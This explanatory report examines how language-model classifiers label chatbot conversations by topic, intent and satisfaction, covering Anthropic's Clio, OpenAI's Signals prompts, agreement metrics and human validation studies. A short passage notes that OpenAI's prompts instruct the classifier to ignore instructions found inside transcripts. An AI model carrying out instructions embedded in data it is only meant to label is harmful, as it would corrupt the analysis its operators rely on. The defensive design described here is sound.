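# Reliability of Language-Model Classifiers for Labelling Intent and Satisfaction in Chat Logs

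## How language models label chat logs

Chat-log labelling means sorting recorded conversations between people and chatbots into categories so that an analyst can count, for example, how many ask for computer code, concern health, or end with an annoyed user. AI companies do this to learn what customers use their products for and to find abuse, and academic researchers do it to study how people take up a new technology. In the large studies, a language model does the sorting, and a model used this way is called a language-model classifier. The analyst writes an instruction, usually a question with guidance on how to answer it, and the model applies it to every message or conversation in the sample.

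Much of what the public knows about chatbot use comes from language-model classifiers. When OpenAI publishes the share of ChatGPT messages that concern work, or Anthropic publishes the share of conversations with its model Claude that concern programming, the figures are based on labels assigned by a language model rather than a person. The reliability of these percentages depends on how the labels were produced and how closely they match the labels a careful human reader, or the user, would have chosen.

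### Why people do not read the chats

By 2025 ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At ten seconds a message, almost 870,000 people would each have to read for eight hours to get through one day's messages. But a random sample of 2,400 is enough to estimate a share to within about two percentage points, and one person could read that many in a day, so scale is a weaker reason to use a language model than it looks. Large samples matter for studying rare uses, small countries or month-by-month trends.

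Privacy is the harder constraint on human review. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's labelling system, points out that users put sensitive personal and business information into their chats, and that reading them is repetitive and sometimes distressing for reviewers. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's large 2025 study, reports that the researchers used automated tools to categorise user messages and did not read them. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's study of its workplace assistant M365 Copilot, drew its main findings on intent from 175,274 prompts that users sent in one week of February 2026, all inside an "eyes-off" environment where no person could open the raw data.

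This protects users but also removes the obvious way to catch a bad label. If a badly phrased question puts conversations into categories that misrepresent them, hardly anyone can notice, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges. Analysts therefore often test their classifiers on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe collecting the conversations through two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and one on GPT-4, that required no account. Before the chat window opened, users had to accept an agreement on the collection and sharing of their data and then confirm a second time. The original release holds about a million conversations, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, is several times larger.

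WildChat's users are an unusual sample. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free, anonymous access may have drawn in people from countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model with explicit material. A few heavy users also dominate the dataset. Tamkin and colleagues ran their own system on it and found that a large share consisted of requests for text to feed into the image generator Midjourney. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which tracks users over time, reports huge unexplained spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period. It also qualifies its findings about individual users, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address. Good results on WildChat are real evidence that a classifier works, but they may not carry over to another service's conversations. When outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, Anthropic found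 that some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

### Four labels for one conversation

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter for a museum job and asks a chatbot to cut it to one page. The chatbot returns a shorter letter. The user complains that the sentence about speaking Spanish is gone, and the chatbot puts it back. The user then asks what salary to request for a job like this. The chatbot gives a range, the user types "ok thanks", and the conversation ends.

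The conversation's topic is fairly easy to identify. It is about a job application, and two readers asked how they knew would point to the same words in the text. They might still choose different labels, since "editing text" and "careers" both fit, but they would be disagreeing about the list of categories.

Intent is what the user wants from the chatbot, and a reader can learn only part of it from the text. The text clearly shows that the user wants a shorter letter and then a figure for pay, but not why. The user may want the museum job, be helping a nephew, or be a careers adviser trying out the tool. Tamkin and colleagues say their system can infer what a conversation is about but cannot determine what the user meant by it, and they list this among the limits that better models will not remove. OpenAI similarly warns readers of its usage data that the labels are "inferred behavioral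 categories, not self-reported attributes."

A label for change of goal records whether the user began to pursue something new partway through. The salary question looks like such a change because the subject moves from a letter to money, but a user who thinks of the whole exchange as "getting the museum job" still has the same goal. In the complaint about Spanish, the user still wants the same letter and is trying to fix a failed attempt at it. Depending on the definition, a classifier could find two changes of goal, one, or none. The text shows the shift of subject but not the user's plan, which determines whether the shift is a new goal or a further step towards the old one.

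Chat logs provide mostly indirect evidence of user satisfaction. If a user asks a chatbot for a letter, complains about the draft, and says "ok thanks" after the chatbot fixes it, they might be content, merely polite, or resigned to writing the letter by hand. The complaint is better evidence, since people seldom complain about text they like, but it doesn't show how the user felt about the corrected version. A person or model that labels the conversation without having taken part in it is a third-party annotator. Only the user can provide a first-party rating, and most users never do.

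### Anthropic's pipeline: open questions, then clusters

A facet is a question the analyst asks about every conversation. The classifier either chooses its answer from a fixed list, called a closed label set, or answers an open-ended facet in free text, in which case the analyst also needs a way to group thousands of differently worded answers. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights, handles both kinds of question, but most of the system is designed for open-ended ones.

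The pipeline starts from a random sample, and the sampling method affects the totals. If the analyst samples the chatbot's replies and then keeps one record per conversation, long conversations are more likely to be included. Sampling conversations directly gives long and short ones equal weight. Tamkin and colleagues used both methods, for different analyses.

Facet extraction comes next. Some facets need no model, since a short program can count the turns in a chat. Others have a fixed range of answers, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how worrying the conversation is. For an open-ended facet such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", the model writes at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. For the museum applicant it might write that the user wants to shorten a cover letter and get advice on salary. The grouping and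 naming that follow work from this summary alone, so anything it omits is lost to them. (Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault in the others was a long conversation from which the summary had dropped some of the requests.)

An embedding model then converts each summary into a list of numbers (768 of them in Clio), with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Each list places its conversation at a point in a space, close to related conversations. Since the numbers describe the summary and not the chat, which conversations are close together depends on the analyst's question. If the question is about the user's request, the museum letter lands near other job applications, but if it is about the user's style of prompting, the letter lands near chats in which people paste in a text and give short orders.

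The k-means algorithm divides these points into groups. It places k centres in the space, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The analyst has to choose k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic does not publish the values it uses, because they would show an abuser how much coordinated traffic could pass without forming its own cluster. The algorithm draws boundaries between groups even though, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, conversations form a continuum.

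At this stage a cluster is only a set of nearby points without a name. A language model receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries are meant to make the name specific, such as "edit cover letters and résumés" rather than "help with writing".

Thousands of names are too many to browse, so the system builds a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicates, assigns every small cluster to one parent, and renames the parents to fit their contents. This repeats at each level. The target number of clusters at each level is the number at the level below multiplied by (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)),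 where n_base is the number of clusters at the bottom, n_top is the number at the top, and L is the number of levels. For 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, that factor is one tenth, so the target sizes are 1,000, 100 and 10.

Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy. A cluster is kept only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts, and a further model pass removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, cites evidence that dropping small clusters is not enough by itself to protect privacy. The size rule also removes rare uses from the results, so the absence of a cluster does not prove that a use never occurs.

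In 2024 Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for facet extraction, and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet for names and hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Facet extraction accounted for $45 of that, because only that step requires a model to read every conversation. The models and prices are now out of date, but the estimate explains why the method spread. A company could label more chats than a person could read in months, for less than a day's wages.

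By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also running the system for outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions and received aggregate results from roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's guidance for them, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), describes the limits of clusters more bluntly than the original paper did. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one topic in two. A small cluster can also lump unrelated activities together, especially now that Anthropic merges some clusters that fall below the minimum size. *CALLIOPE* objects to the whole design on similar grounds: a model writes a rich description, the embedding compresses it into a list of numbers, and another model then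 has to reconstruct what the group had in common.

Each conversation also goes into exactly one cluster per facet. The museum applicant's conversation will probably be grouped with the cover letters, leaving no record of the salary question. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics and so could lose information this way. *SHIP* (2026), a system with formal privacy guarantees, tries to label every topic in a conversation but can also miss some. In one matched pair of artificial test chats, it recovered all three topics of the first in the right order but reduced the five topics of the second to "programming".

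For these reasons, Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure prevalence, the true share of conversations that have some property. It recommends using fixed categories to count conversations and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

### OpenAI's pipeline: a list fixed in advance

OpenAI has used fixed categories for its public statistics from the start. Its data series, OpenAI Signals, uses a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults' consumer accounts, and *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026. A classifier assigns each message one of 24 topics, such as translation, computer programming, or cooking and recipes. The list includes "other" and "unclear" for messages that fit no other topic. OpenAI combines the 24 topics into seven broad groups for publication. A separate classification labels each message's intent as Asking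 if the user seeks information or advice, Doing if the user wants the chatbot to produce something or carry out a task, and Expressing if the user wants neither. The published shares are weighted counts of these labels, with no embedding or clustering. OpenAI adds a little random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out from the totals whether a particular message was in the sample.

The classifier labels single messages rather than whole chats because some people never start a new chat. David Deming, a co-author of the study that first used these labels, explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane …* (2025) that many users keep "one never-ending conversation" that jumps between subjects. The classifier also receives some of the earlier messages as context.

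The totals depend on whether conversations or messages are counted. In Anthropic's open-ended clusters, the museum applicant's conversation counts once, under job applications. OpenAI's method would count its four user messages separately, probably two as Writing and one as a request for information or advice, while the "ok thanks" might be labelled chitchat. If the chatbot had needed ten attempts to get the letter right, the same conversation would have added ten messages to Writing. Both ways of counting are valid, but OpenAI's figure for programming is a percentage of messages and Anthropic's is a percentage of conversations, so a gap between them may reflect the units as well as the users.

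A fixed list makes results comparable from month to month, provided that the classifier version (the exact combination of model, prompt and settings) stays the same. However, it can't identify topics that aren't on it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with OpenAI's 2025 paper, used both a fixed list and clustering on the same conversations. The researchers first applied OpenAI's 24 topics, using GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's published prompt, so that they could compare their categories with OpenAI's. They found these categories coarse. Seeking Information, for example, included questions about symptoms, celebrity trivia and points of law. They therefore also embedded the conversations, grouped them into 500 small clusters, and merged those into between 36 and 53 topics per country. The clusters covered 91 to 95%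 of the conversations. Using both methods seems the sensible default when resources allow.

### How to measure whether a label is right

People test a classifier by labelling some of the same conversations by hand. These human labels are called reference labels, and accuracy is the share of these conversations where the classifier's label matches the reference label. Accuracy is the most often quoted measure, but it is also the easiest to misread because it combines two kinds of error that matter separately.

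Suppose people judge the user to be dissatisfied in 100 of 1,000 conversations, a prevalence of 10%. A classifier flags 60 of those 100 and mistakenly flags 45 of the other 900. Its sensitivity (called recall in many papers), the share of true cases it catches, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged, is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Its accuracy is 91.5%. The classifier flags 105 users in total, which is close to the correct 100 only because the 40 cases it missed and the 45 it wrongly flagged nearly cancel. At a prevalence far from 10%, these errors would not cancel, and the same classifier would give a badly wrong total.

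High accuracy is also cheap when one answer dominates. A program that labelled all 1,000 users satisfied without reading a word would be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa guards against this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Let two labellers agree on 90 conversations out of 100. If each calls half of them satisfied, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Now let each call 90 of the 100 satisfied. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The counts behind the second case show why:

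| | Labeller B: satisfied | Labeller B: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A: satisfied | 85 | 5 |
| Labeller A: not satisfied | 5 | 5 |

Each labeller marked ten users as unhappy, but they agreed on only five. That is a poor result for a study of unhappy users, and it isn't visible in the 90% agreement rate. The program that labels everyone satisfied gets a kappa of zero.

A classifier can have high accuracy and still undercount dissatisfaction. *WildFeedback* (2024) compared a GPT model's labels for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction with human labels. For satisfaction, the model's accuracy was 91.7%, but kappa was 0.685. For dissatisfaction, accuracy was 81.8%, kappa was 0.504 and sensitivity was only 48.4%, although 83.3% of the model's flags were correct. The three percentages for dissatisfaction imply that people saw it in about 30% of the test items, while the model flagged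 about 17%. A company that published the model's count would have understated dissatisfaction by about two fifths.

The human labellers in that comparison reached a kappa of only 0.541 with one another on dissatisfaction, so the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed among themselves. That is a fair defence of the model, but also a reason to doubt the reference labels. Kappa measures agreement between labellers, none of whom was the user, so even a high kappa wouldn't show that the labels were correct. Two annotators who both read "ok thanks" as contentment agree perfectly, even if the museum applicant then wrote the letter by hand.

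## Defining the labels and choosing what the classifier reads

A better classifier cannot fix errors caused by a vague definition. If an analyst has not decided whether applying for a job counts as work, neither a person nor a language model can label the museum applicant's messages correctly, because no correct label exists yet. Bad prompt wording can also make a whole result unusable. In 2026 Anthropic removed one facet from the results it sent to the Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions.

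Most faults are less obvious, and outsiders can look for them only when the analyst publishes the exact wording, as OpenAI has done for the prompts behind its Signals series.

### OpenAI's prompts for work, topic and intent

The prompts appear in the documentation for version 1.0 of Signals, which covers July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's researchers first used them for the company's 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) documents the third version of the series in a separate data dictionary, which anyone using the later months should check for changes.

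All three prompts include a transcript and ask about the last user message in it. The prompts for work and intent also tell the model not to follow any instructions in the transcript. Chats are full of instructions, and a model might otherwise carry out a request to translate a sentence instead of labelling the message.

The work prompt requires a yes or no answer on whether the message seems likely to be "related to doing some work/employment". It includes one easy example of each: rewriting an HR complaint is work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples is not. It gives no guidance on homework, volunteering, or learning to code in the hope of a better job. The museum application is related to employment but is hardly "doing some work", and the slash leaves it unclear which word counts. David Deming, a co-author of the paper, says that the model received no information about the user's education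 or occupation, although this would probably have improved its guesses.

The definition of work affects a prominent statistic. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. The fall is probably real, because a loose definition that stays the same usually distorts the level of a series more than its direction. The size of the fall is less certain, because if more students or job-seekers join, they bring more borderline messages, which the prompt has no clear rule for labelling.

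The topic prompt is much fuller. It describes each of the 24 topics in a line and gives five or six example messages for every topic except "other" and "unclear", some of them in French or Spanish. The examples settle many cases, but they also draw boundaries that a reader of the published totals would not guess:

| Example in the prompt | Topic | Published group |
|---|---|---|
| "How to cook salmon." | Cooking and recipes | Seeking Information |
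| "What's the best way to clean hardwood floors?" | How-to advice | Practical Guidance |
| "What is regenerative agriculture?" | Specific information | Seeking Information |
| "How do black holes work?" | Tutoring or teaching | Practical Guidance |
| "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" | Relationships and personal reflection | Self-Expression |
| A request in Spanish for anniversary gift ideas | Creative ideation | Practical Guidance |

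These category boundaries are defensible, but a shift from Seeking Information to Practical Guidance could mean that people ask for explanations where they used to ask for facts, or only that they phrase the same questions differently. Ambiguity between two topics in the same category doesn't affect the category's published total. For example, the museum applicant's first message could count as editing the user's own text or as help with a cover letter, but OpenAI puts both topics under Writing.

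Under the intent prompt, a request for information or advice is Asking if the answer would inform the user or help with a decision, and any request for output "created primarily by the model" is Doing. Both definitions come with five examples, but Expressing, the category for everything else, has none. OpenAI's public page describes Expressing more narrowly, as a user expressing views or feelings. Under the prompt, "ok thanks" and "asdf" both count as Expressing, so the share of Expressing messages is a poor measure of how often people confide in ChatGPT.

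### Two borderline messages

A critical blog post with the same title as the paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, lists the labels that several hard-to-classify messages received. "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" was labelled Asking, though the blogger would have chosen Doing. The user literally asks for advice, which counts as Asking under the prompt. But the first example under Doing is a request to make an email more formal, and someone who asks how to improve an email would probably be glad to get a better version back. The prompt has no rule for choosing between the form of a request and the reply the user hopes for. The phrase about output doesn't help, because the model writes the whole reply in either case.

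One more sentence in the prompt would resolve the ambiguity, such as an instruction to choose Doing whenever the user supplies a text and wants it improved, however they phrase the request. The opposite rule would also work. Without any rule, a polite user and a blunt one with the same need may get different labels, and a comparison between countries or languages would partly measure differences in politeness.

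Another message, "helm set env variable during installation", reads like a web search about Helm, a program for installing software on clusters of computers. Its label was Doing, but the blogger thought it was closer to Asking. The user may want a command to paste, which is an output, or an explanation of how a setting works, which is information, and the same reply would serve both. Deming reports that messages in the Technical Help group split about evenly between Asking and Doing, and suggests that programmers sometimes want code written and sometimes want help with debugging. Part of the split may instead come from fragments like this one, which fit either label.

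Two messages show that the gaps exist, but not how many messages fall into them. To find out, an analyst can collect the cases on which labellers disagree and count how many involve the same boundary.

### A message, its context or the whole conversation

The same blogger invented a conversation that was about work throughout but ended casually, and the work prompt returned "not work". Whether this is an error depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what gets labelled. Suppose an accountant sends four messages about a quarterly report and then types "thanks". A study that labels whole conversations would record one work conversation, while one that labels messages would record four work messages and a fifth that could be labelled either way. A study that kept only the final message of each chat might record no work at all.

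OpenAI samples from all messages, not just final ones, so the blogger is wrong that a closing "thanks" gets the whole thread misclassified. The four messages about the report can each be selected too. Workers' thanks and acknowledgements may still count as non-work, which would lower the work share somewhat.

A message is often unclear on its own. "Make it shorter" could refer to a legal brief or a love poem. A whole conversation gives the most context, but it is a poor unit to label when users never start a new chat. Deming and his colleagues therefore labelled single messages and gave the model the ten messages before each one as context.

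This compromise also has drawbacks. The classifier can't read a contract that the user pasted in fifteen messages ago. In an endless chat, the ten earlier messages may be about something else, and ten messages about a budget could make a question about dinner look like work. The transcript also stops at the message being labelled, so the classifier can't use a follow-up such as "no, just rewrite it for me", which would have settled the label for the professional email.

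A classifier that reads the whole conversation sees the follow-up, but a single label then has to cover everything. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, which suggests how many are affected. The share would presumably be higher on a service where many users never start a new conversation. A question that people tend to add at the end of another task, like the museum applicant's question about salary, will probably go unrecorded more often than the tasks that open a chat.

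A classifier that can give a conversation several labels may assign too many. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, asked GPT-4 for both the main label and every label that applied. In the second task, GPT-4 missed few of the labels that human annotators chose but added many that they had not.

The analyst also has to decide whether the classifier reads the chatbot's replies. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used a language model to read the person's side of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of people in the United States. Leaving out the replies keeps the chatbot's wording from influencing the label, but a message such as "yes, do that" is hard to interpret without the offer it accepts.

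The Rutgers study assigns each conversation one main subject from a list of 28, which includes work. Health is the most common, at one conversation in ten, so work must account for less than that. In OpenAI's data for the same product, the figure for work is 32.2%. The two figures measure different things, so neither can be used to correct the other. If a nurse checks a dosage during a shift, the Rutgers study could count the conversation under health, while OpenAI could label the message as work because it asks a separate yes-or-no question about work, whatever the topic. This difference in definition may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also have different users, and Rutgers counts conversations while OpenAI counts messages.

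### Drawing up the list of categories

An analyst who wants a closed label set can borrow one or build one, and OpenAI did both. According to Deming, it adapted its topics from a classifier that its internal research teams already used. For job activities it used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work, whose middle level has 332 activities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 of these activities across nearly 100 countries. A borrowed list lets researchers match chatbot use to other economic statistics, but it may fit chats badly. In OpenAI's prompt, the message "french revolution causes" is an example of the work activity "Research historical or social issues", though the message looks more like homework.

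Researchers can also write a new list of labels by hand after reading a sample of chats, but this is slow and requires knowledge of the field. Wan and colleagues had a language model do it instead. The model first summarised each conversation in about 20 words, using instructions that stated the study's purpose. It drafted a list from the first batch of 200 summaries. For each later batch, it judged how well the current list fitted the new summaries, identified problems and revised the list. A final prompt told the model to check the list's quality and format. The researchers ran the procedure ten times, kept the list that did best on separate data, edited it lightly for clarity, and then used it to label chats.

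*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), which tests model-made category lists in software engineering, still uses the method as a baseline. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) changes how the batches are filled by clustering the summaries first and taking some from each cluster in turn, which should stop the most common uses from crowding out the rest. It stops revising the list once the list's score has not improved for three rounds.

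Wan and colleagues compared their lists with lists made by clustering, and found that some clustering methods produced accurate topics but failed to capture intent. Embeddings group texts by topic, so a request to write a history essay ends up near a question about history, even though one user wants an essay and the other a fact. Three of the researchers did the human rating, but they did not know which method had produced each list.

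The analyst chooses how many categories to use, so the number is not a finding about users. Wan and colleagues asked for 10 intents and 25 topics. Shah, White and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, asked for four to six intents, also from conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their first list had information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. In a later list, drawn from both search queries and chat requests, "ask for advice or recommendation" replaced "problem solving".

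Both groups tested coverage by adding an "Other" option and counting how often the model used it. Shah and colleagues suggest adding categories if that share exceeds about 5%. In their final run, GPT-4 put none of almost 17,000 requests in "Other", and Wan and colleagues report less than 0.5%. These low rates are weaker evidence of good coverage than they seem. Real logs contain stray keystrokes and half-finished messages, so a count of zero suggests that the model put even those in a named category, and nearly anything can fit a category as broad as "learn". OpenAI weakens the test further by telling the model in its topic prompt that "other" should be "pretty rare".

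### Revising the codebook

A codebook is a written guide that defines each category and explains how to apply it. Shah and colleagues found that theirs was unclear when two annotators used it to label ten pieces of conversation separately and agreed on three. On ten new pieces, they agreed on four.

A senior researcher then reviewed the disagreements with the annotators. Most came from guesses about why the user had asked. For "Does the state of Washington have income tax?", one annotator would often choose Learning, on the theory that the user was studying something, though nothing in the message showed this. The group decided to label only what the text supports. They also had GPT-4 clarify the two definitions and add negative examples, which are cases that do not belong in a category. Disagreement then fell to 20%.

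The percentages are rough because the samples are so small. The annotators had also discussed the categories at length by then, so some of the improvement may have come from those discussions rather than from the codebook. A stricter test would be to give the codebook to someone who missed the discussions. The boundary between Learning and Information Retrieval still caused trouble after the revision, when GPT-4 and the human annotators labelled 124 new conversations. Shah and colleagues sided with GPT-4 because it had stuck to the text. Defining the labels that way is reasonable, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was right about what those users wanted.

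### Why "Doing" fell while "directive" use rose

In mid-2024 ChatGPT messages were split evenly between Asking and Doing. By July 2025 Asking had risen to 52% and Doing had declined. Meanwhile Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, found a rise in "directive" conversations, in which users delegate a task to Claude completely. These trends do not necessarily mean that people were delegating less to ChatGPT and more to Claude.

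Deming says the results differ partly because the companies used different prompts, but mainly because Anthropic classified only the messages it could match to job tasks, while OpenAI classified all messages.

The wording alone could produce opposite trends. The museum applicant asks for a shorter letter and then has a mistake corrected, which makes two Doing messages. The conversation is not a clear case of complete delegation, because the user checked the draft and sent it back. If chatbots improve and get the first draft right more often, more of these conversations will be directive, and each will contribute one Doing message instead of two. Directive use would rise and Doing would fall, even though users want the same things as before.

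The choice of messages could have the same effect. Deming reports that work fell from about half of ChatGPT messages to 27% in a year, and that Doing is more common at work. If Doing rose from 60% to 65% of work messages and stayed at 40% of the others (invented percentages), its overall share would go from 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 40% = 50% to 0.27 × 65% + 0.73 × 40% = 47%. It would fall overall despite rising at work, because work messages became a smaller part of the total.

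OpenAI publishes the intent shares separately for work and non-work messages, so readers can check whether the share for Doing fell in both. This split brings the comparison closer to Anthropic's, but a message can match a job task without being work, as the French Revolution example shows. To separate the effects of wording, selection and real differences between users, researchers would have to apply both definitions to the same conversations.

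### What to write down before labelling

An analyst who settles the definitions after seeing the totals can pick whichever gives the more striking trend. A study should therefore record these choices first:

1. Which users and products the sample covers. Signals excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so programmers who move from ChatGPT to Codex lower the measured share of programming even if they program more.
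2. What receives a label, what the classifier reads, and what the totals count. If the classifier reads ten earlier messages, the record should state whether the chatbot's replies are among them.
3. Whether an item can have several labels and, if not, which one wins. OpenAI's topic prompt chooses the one most relevant to the last message.
4. How to apply each category, with examples on both sides of its boundaries, the evidence a label requires, and an option for cases where nothing fits or there is nothing notable to report.
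5. The denominator of every percentage. Signals has one file for the share of work messages that are Writing and another for the share of Writing messages that are work. Deming puts the first at about 40%, which reveals nothing about the second.

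## Checking topic and intent labels against human annotators

An analyst can check the classifier by having people apply the written definitions to a sample of conversations and comparing their labels with the classifier's. The result depends strongly on whether these people choose labels themselves or only approve the classifier's. A reviewer who only has to approve a label will tend to accept any that seems reasonable, even if they might have chosen a different one on their own.

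### A blind check of 1,600 sessions

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the more careful checks. The paper reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot based in Singapore, to a warm or a businesslike version. It classifies users' intent as getting a task done, socialising, or exploring knowledge, with a fourth label for messages without real content.

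To check these labels, the researchers randomly sampled 1,600 first sessions, 200 for each combination of chatbot version and intent label. Two trained research assistants independently labelled every session without knowing the classifier's label or which version the user had used. They settled disagreements by discussion or referred them to a third reviewer.

The classifier matched the final human label in 83.9% of sessions, and the two assistants had a kappa of 0.842 with each other. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the first figure has to be converted before the two can be compared. Each of the classifier's four labels makes up a quarter of the sample, so chance agreement is 25% regardless of how often people chose each label. The classifier's kappa is therefore (0.839 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.79. The assistants' agreement gives a benchmark for the classifier, which agreed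 with the final human label slightly less than they agreed with each other.

Results also varied by category, which the overall figure does not show. Precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, ranged from 72.3% to 90.5%, and sensitivity from 77.3% to 91.6%. Anyone studying the category with the lowest precision can expect more than a quarter of the sessions given that label not to belong there.

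Sampling equal numbers from each category ensures enough examples of the rare ones, but the overall accuracy then doesn't reflect the real mix of sessions. Sessions without real content were about 5% of all first sessions but a quarter of the sample. Depending on which category had the 72.3% precision, accuracy on the real mix could be from about 80% to 88%. To calculate it, an analyst has to weight each category's result by its share of the log.

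Li and colleagues also compared the classifier's error rates on the two versions of the chatbot. A higher error rate on one version could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot's manner. The rates were 16.3% and 16.0%, which is reassuring, although with 800 sessions per version the true gap could be as large as about 4 points.

These results provide little evidence about prompts like OpenAI's, because no language model labelled each message individually. Usage records identified some tasks directly, such as file uploads. Software grouped the remaining messages into clusters, a language model named the clusters and helped sort them into intents, and each message took its cluster's label.

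### Agreement on fresh messages

People who have just spent weeks debating a codebook agree unusually well on how to apply it. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, measured how much of that agreement remains on new material. They collected 16,851 messages that students in a university AI course sent to a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT. Their codebook has eight broad labels, such as Writing and Conceptual Questions, divided into 31 specific ones.

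Two people labelled 150 messages, compared their answers and revised the instructions until they reached a kappa of 0.910 on the broad labels and 0.788 on the specific ones. Two more annotators then labelled the same messages using the finished instructions. Average agreement among the four was 0.740 on the broad labels and 0.575 on the specific ones. All four then labelled 154 new messages without further discussion, and agreement fell to 0.578 and 0.538.

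The last pair is the best guide to the rest of the dataset, because nobody had adjusted the instructions to fit those messages. The first pair alone would have made the broad labels look almost indisputable. On the 154 messages used for the last pair, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human annotators at 0.582 on the broad labels and 0.493 on the specific ones. It did about as well as another person would have, on a task that people find hard to do consistently.

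Some classifiers see only part of a long message. If annotators see the same truncated text, the check measures only how well the classifier labels the text it receives. Giving annotators the full message also captures errors caused by truncation, so it is usually the better check for people who rely on the totals.

### How Anthropic checked Clio

In Anthropic's published validation of Clio, which is larger than most, people mainly approved or rejected the system's output. Tamkin and colleagues report 96% accuracy for Clio's summaries, combining results from two groups of 100 conversations. Reviewers approved 93% of summaries of randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and 98% of summaries of conversations that Anthropic's safety software had flagged. The 93% figure is better for a study of ordinary use, but with 100 conversations the true value could be from about 86% to 97%.

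Tamkin and colleagues used the same 200 conversations to test Clio's score for how worrying a conversation is, from 1 to 5. The model's scores and the human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, meaning that they put the conversations in a similar order. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores only to compare conversations. The correlation would not support a claim about how many conversations score 4 or more, because a model that scored every conversation one point higher than people did would still get a perfect correlation.

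Reviewers then checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters built from random conversations and 96% of those built from flagged ones. The inaccurate titles in the flagged group were usually too vague about the type of harm. Reviewers also found accurate titles for 97% of the broader categories that group the clusters.

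The 3% figure comes from reviewers looking inside each cluster for conversations that didn't fit. They did not search the other clusters for conversations that belonged there. A cluster about cover letters could therefore contain only cover-letter conversations and still miss half of those in the sample, because the rest were placed under job applications or business writing. Precision is high but sensitivity is unknown, which is another reason not to treat cluster sizes as prevalence.

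The reviewers also saw Clio's answer before judging it. For the museum applicant's conversation, they might approve "edit cover letters", but they would probably have approved "advise on job applications" too. Two people choosing independently between those labels could easily disagree. Approval rates therefore tend to be higher than agreement rates from blind labelling. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers of the same item agreed.

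Asking reviewers to approve the model's free-text summaries is still a sensible way to check them, since two people rarely write the same sentence. An analyst can make the check stricter by mixing in summaries with deliberate errors, such as a missing request, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Artificial chats with known topics

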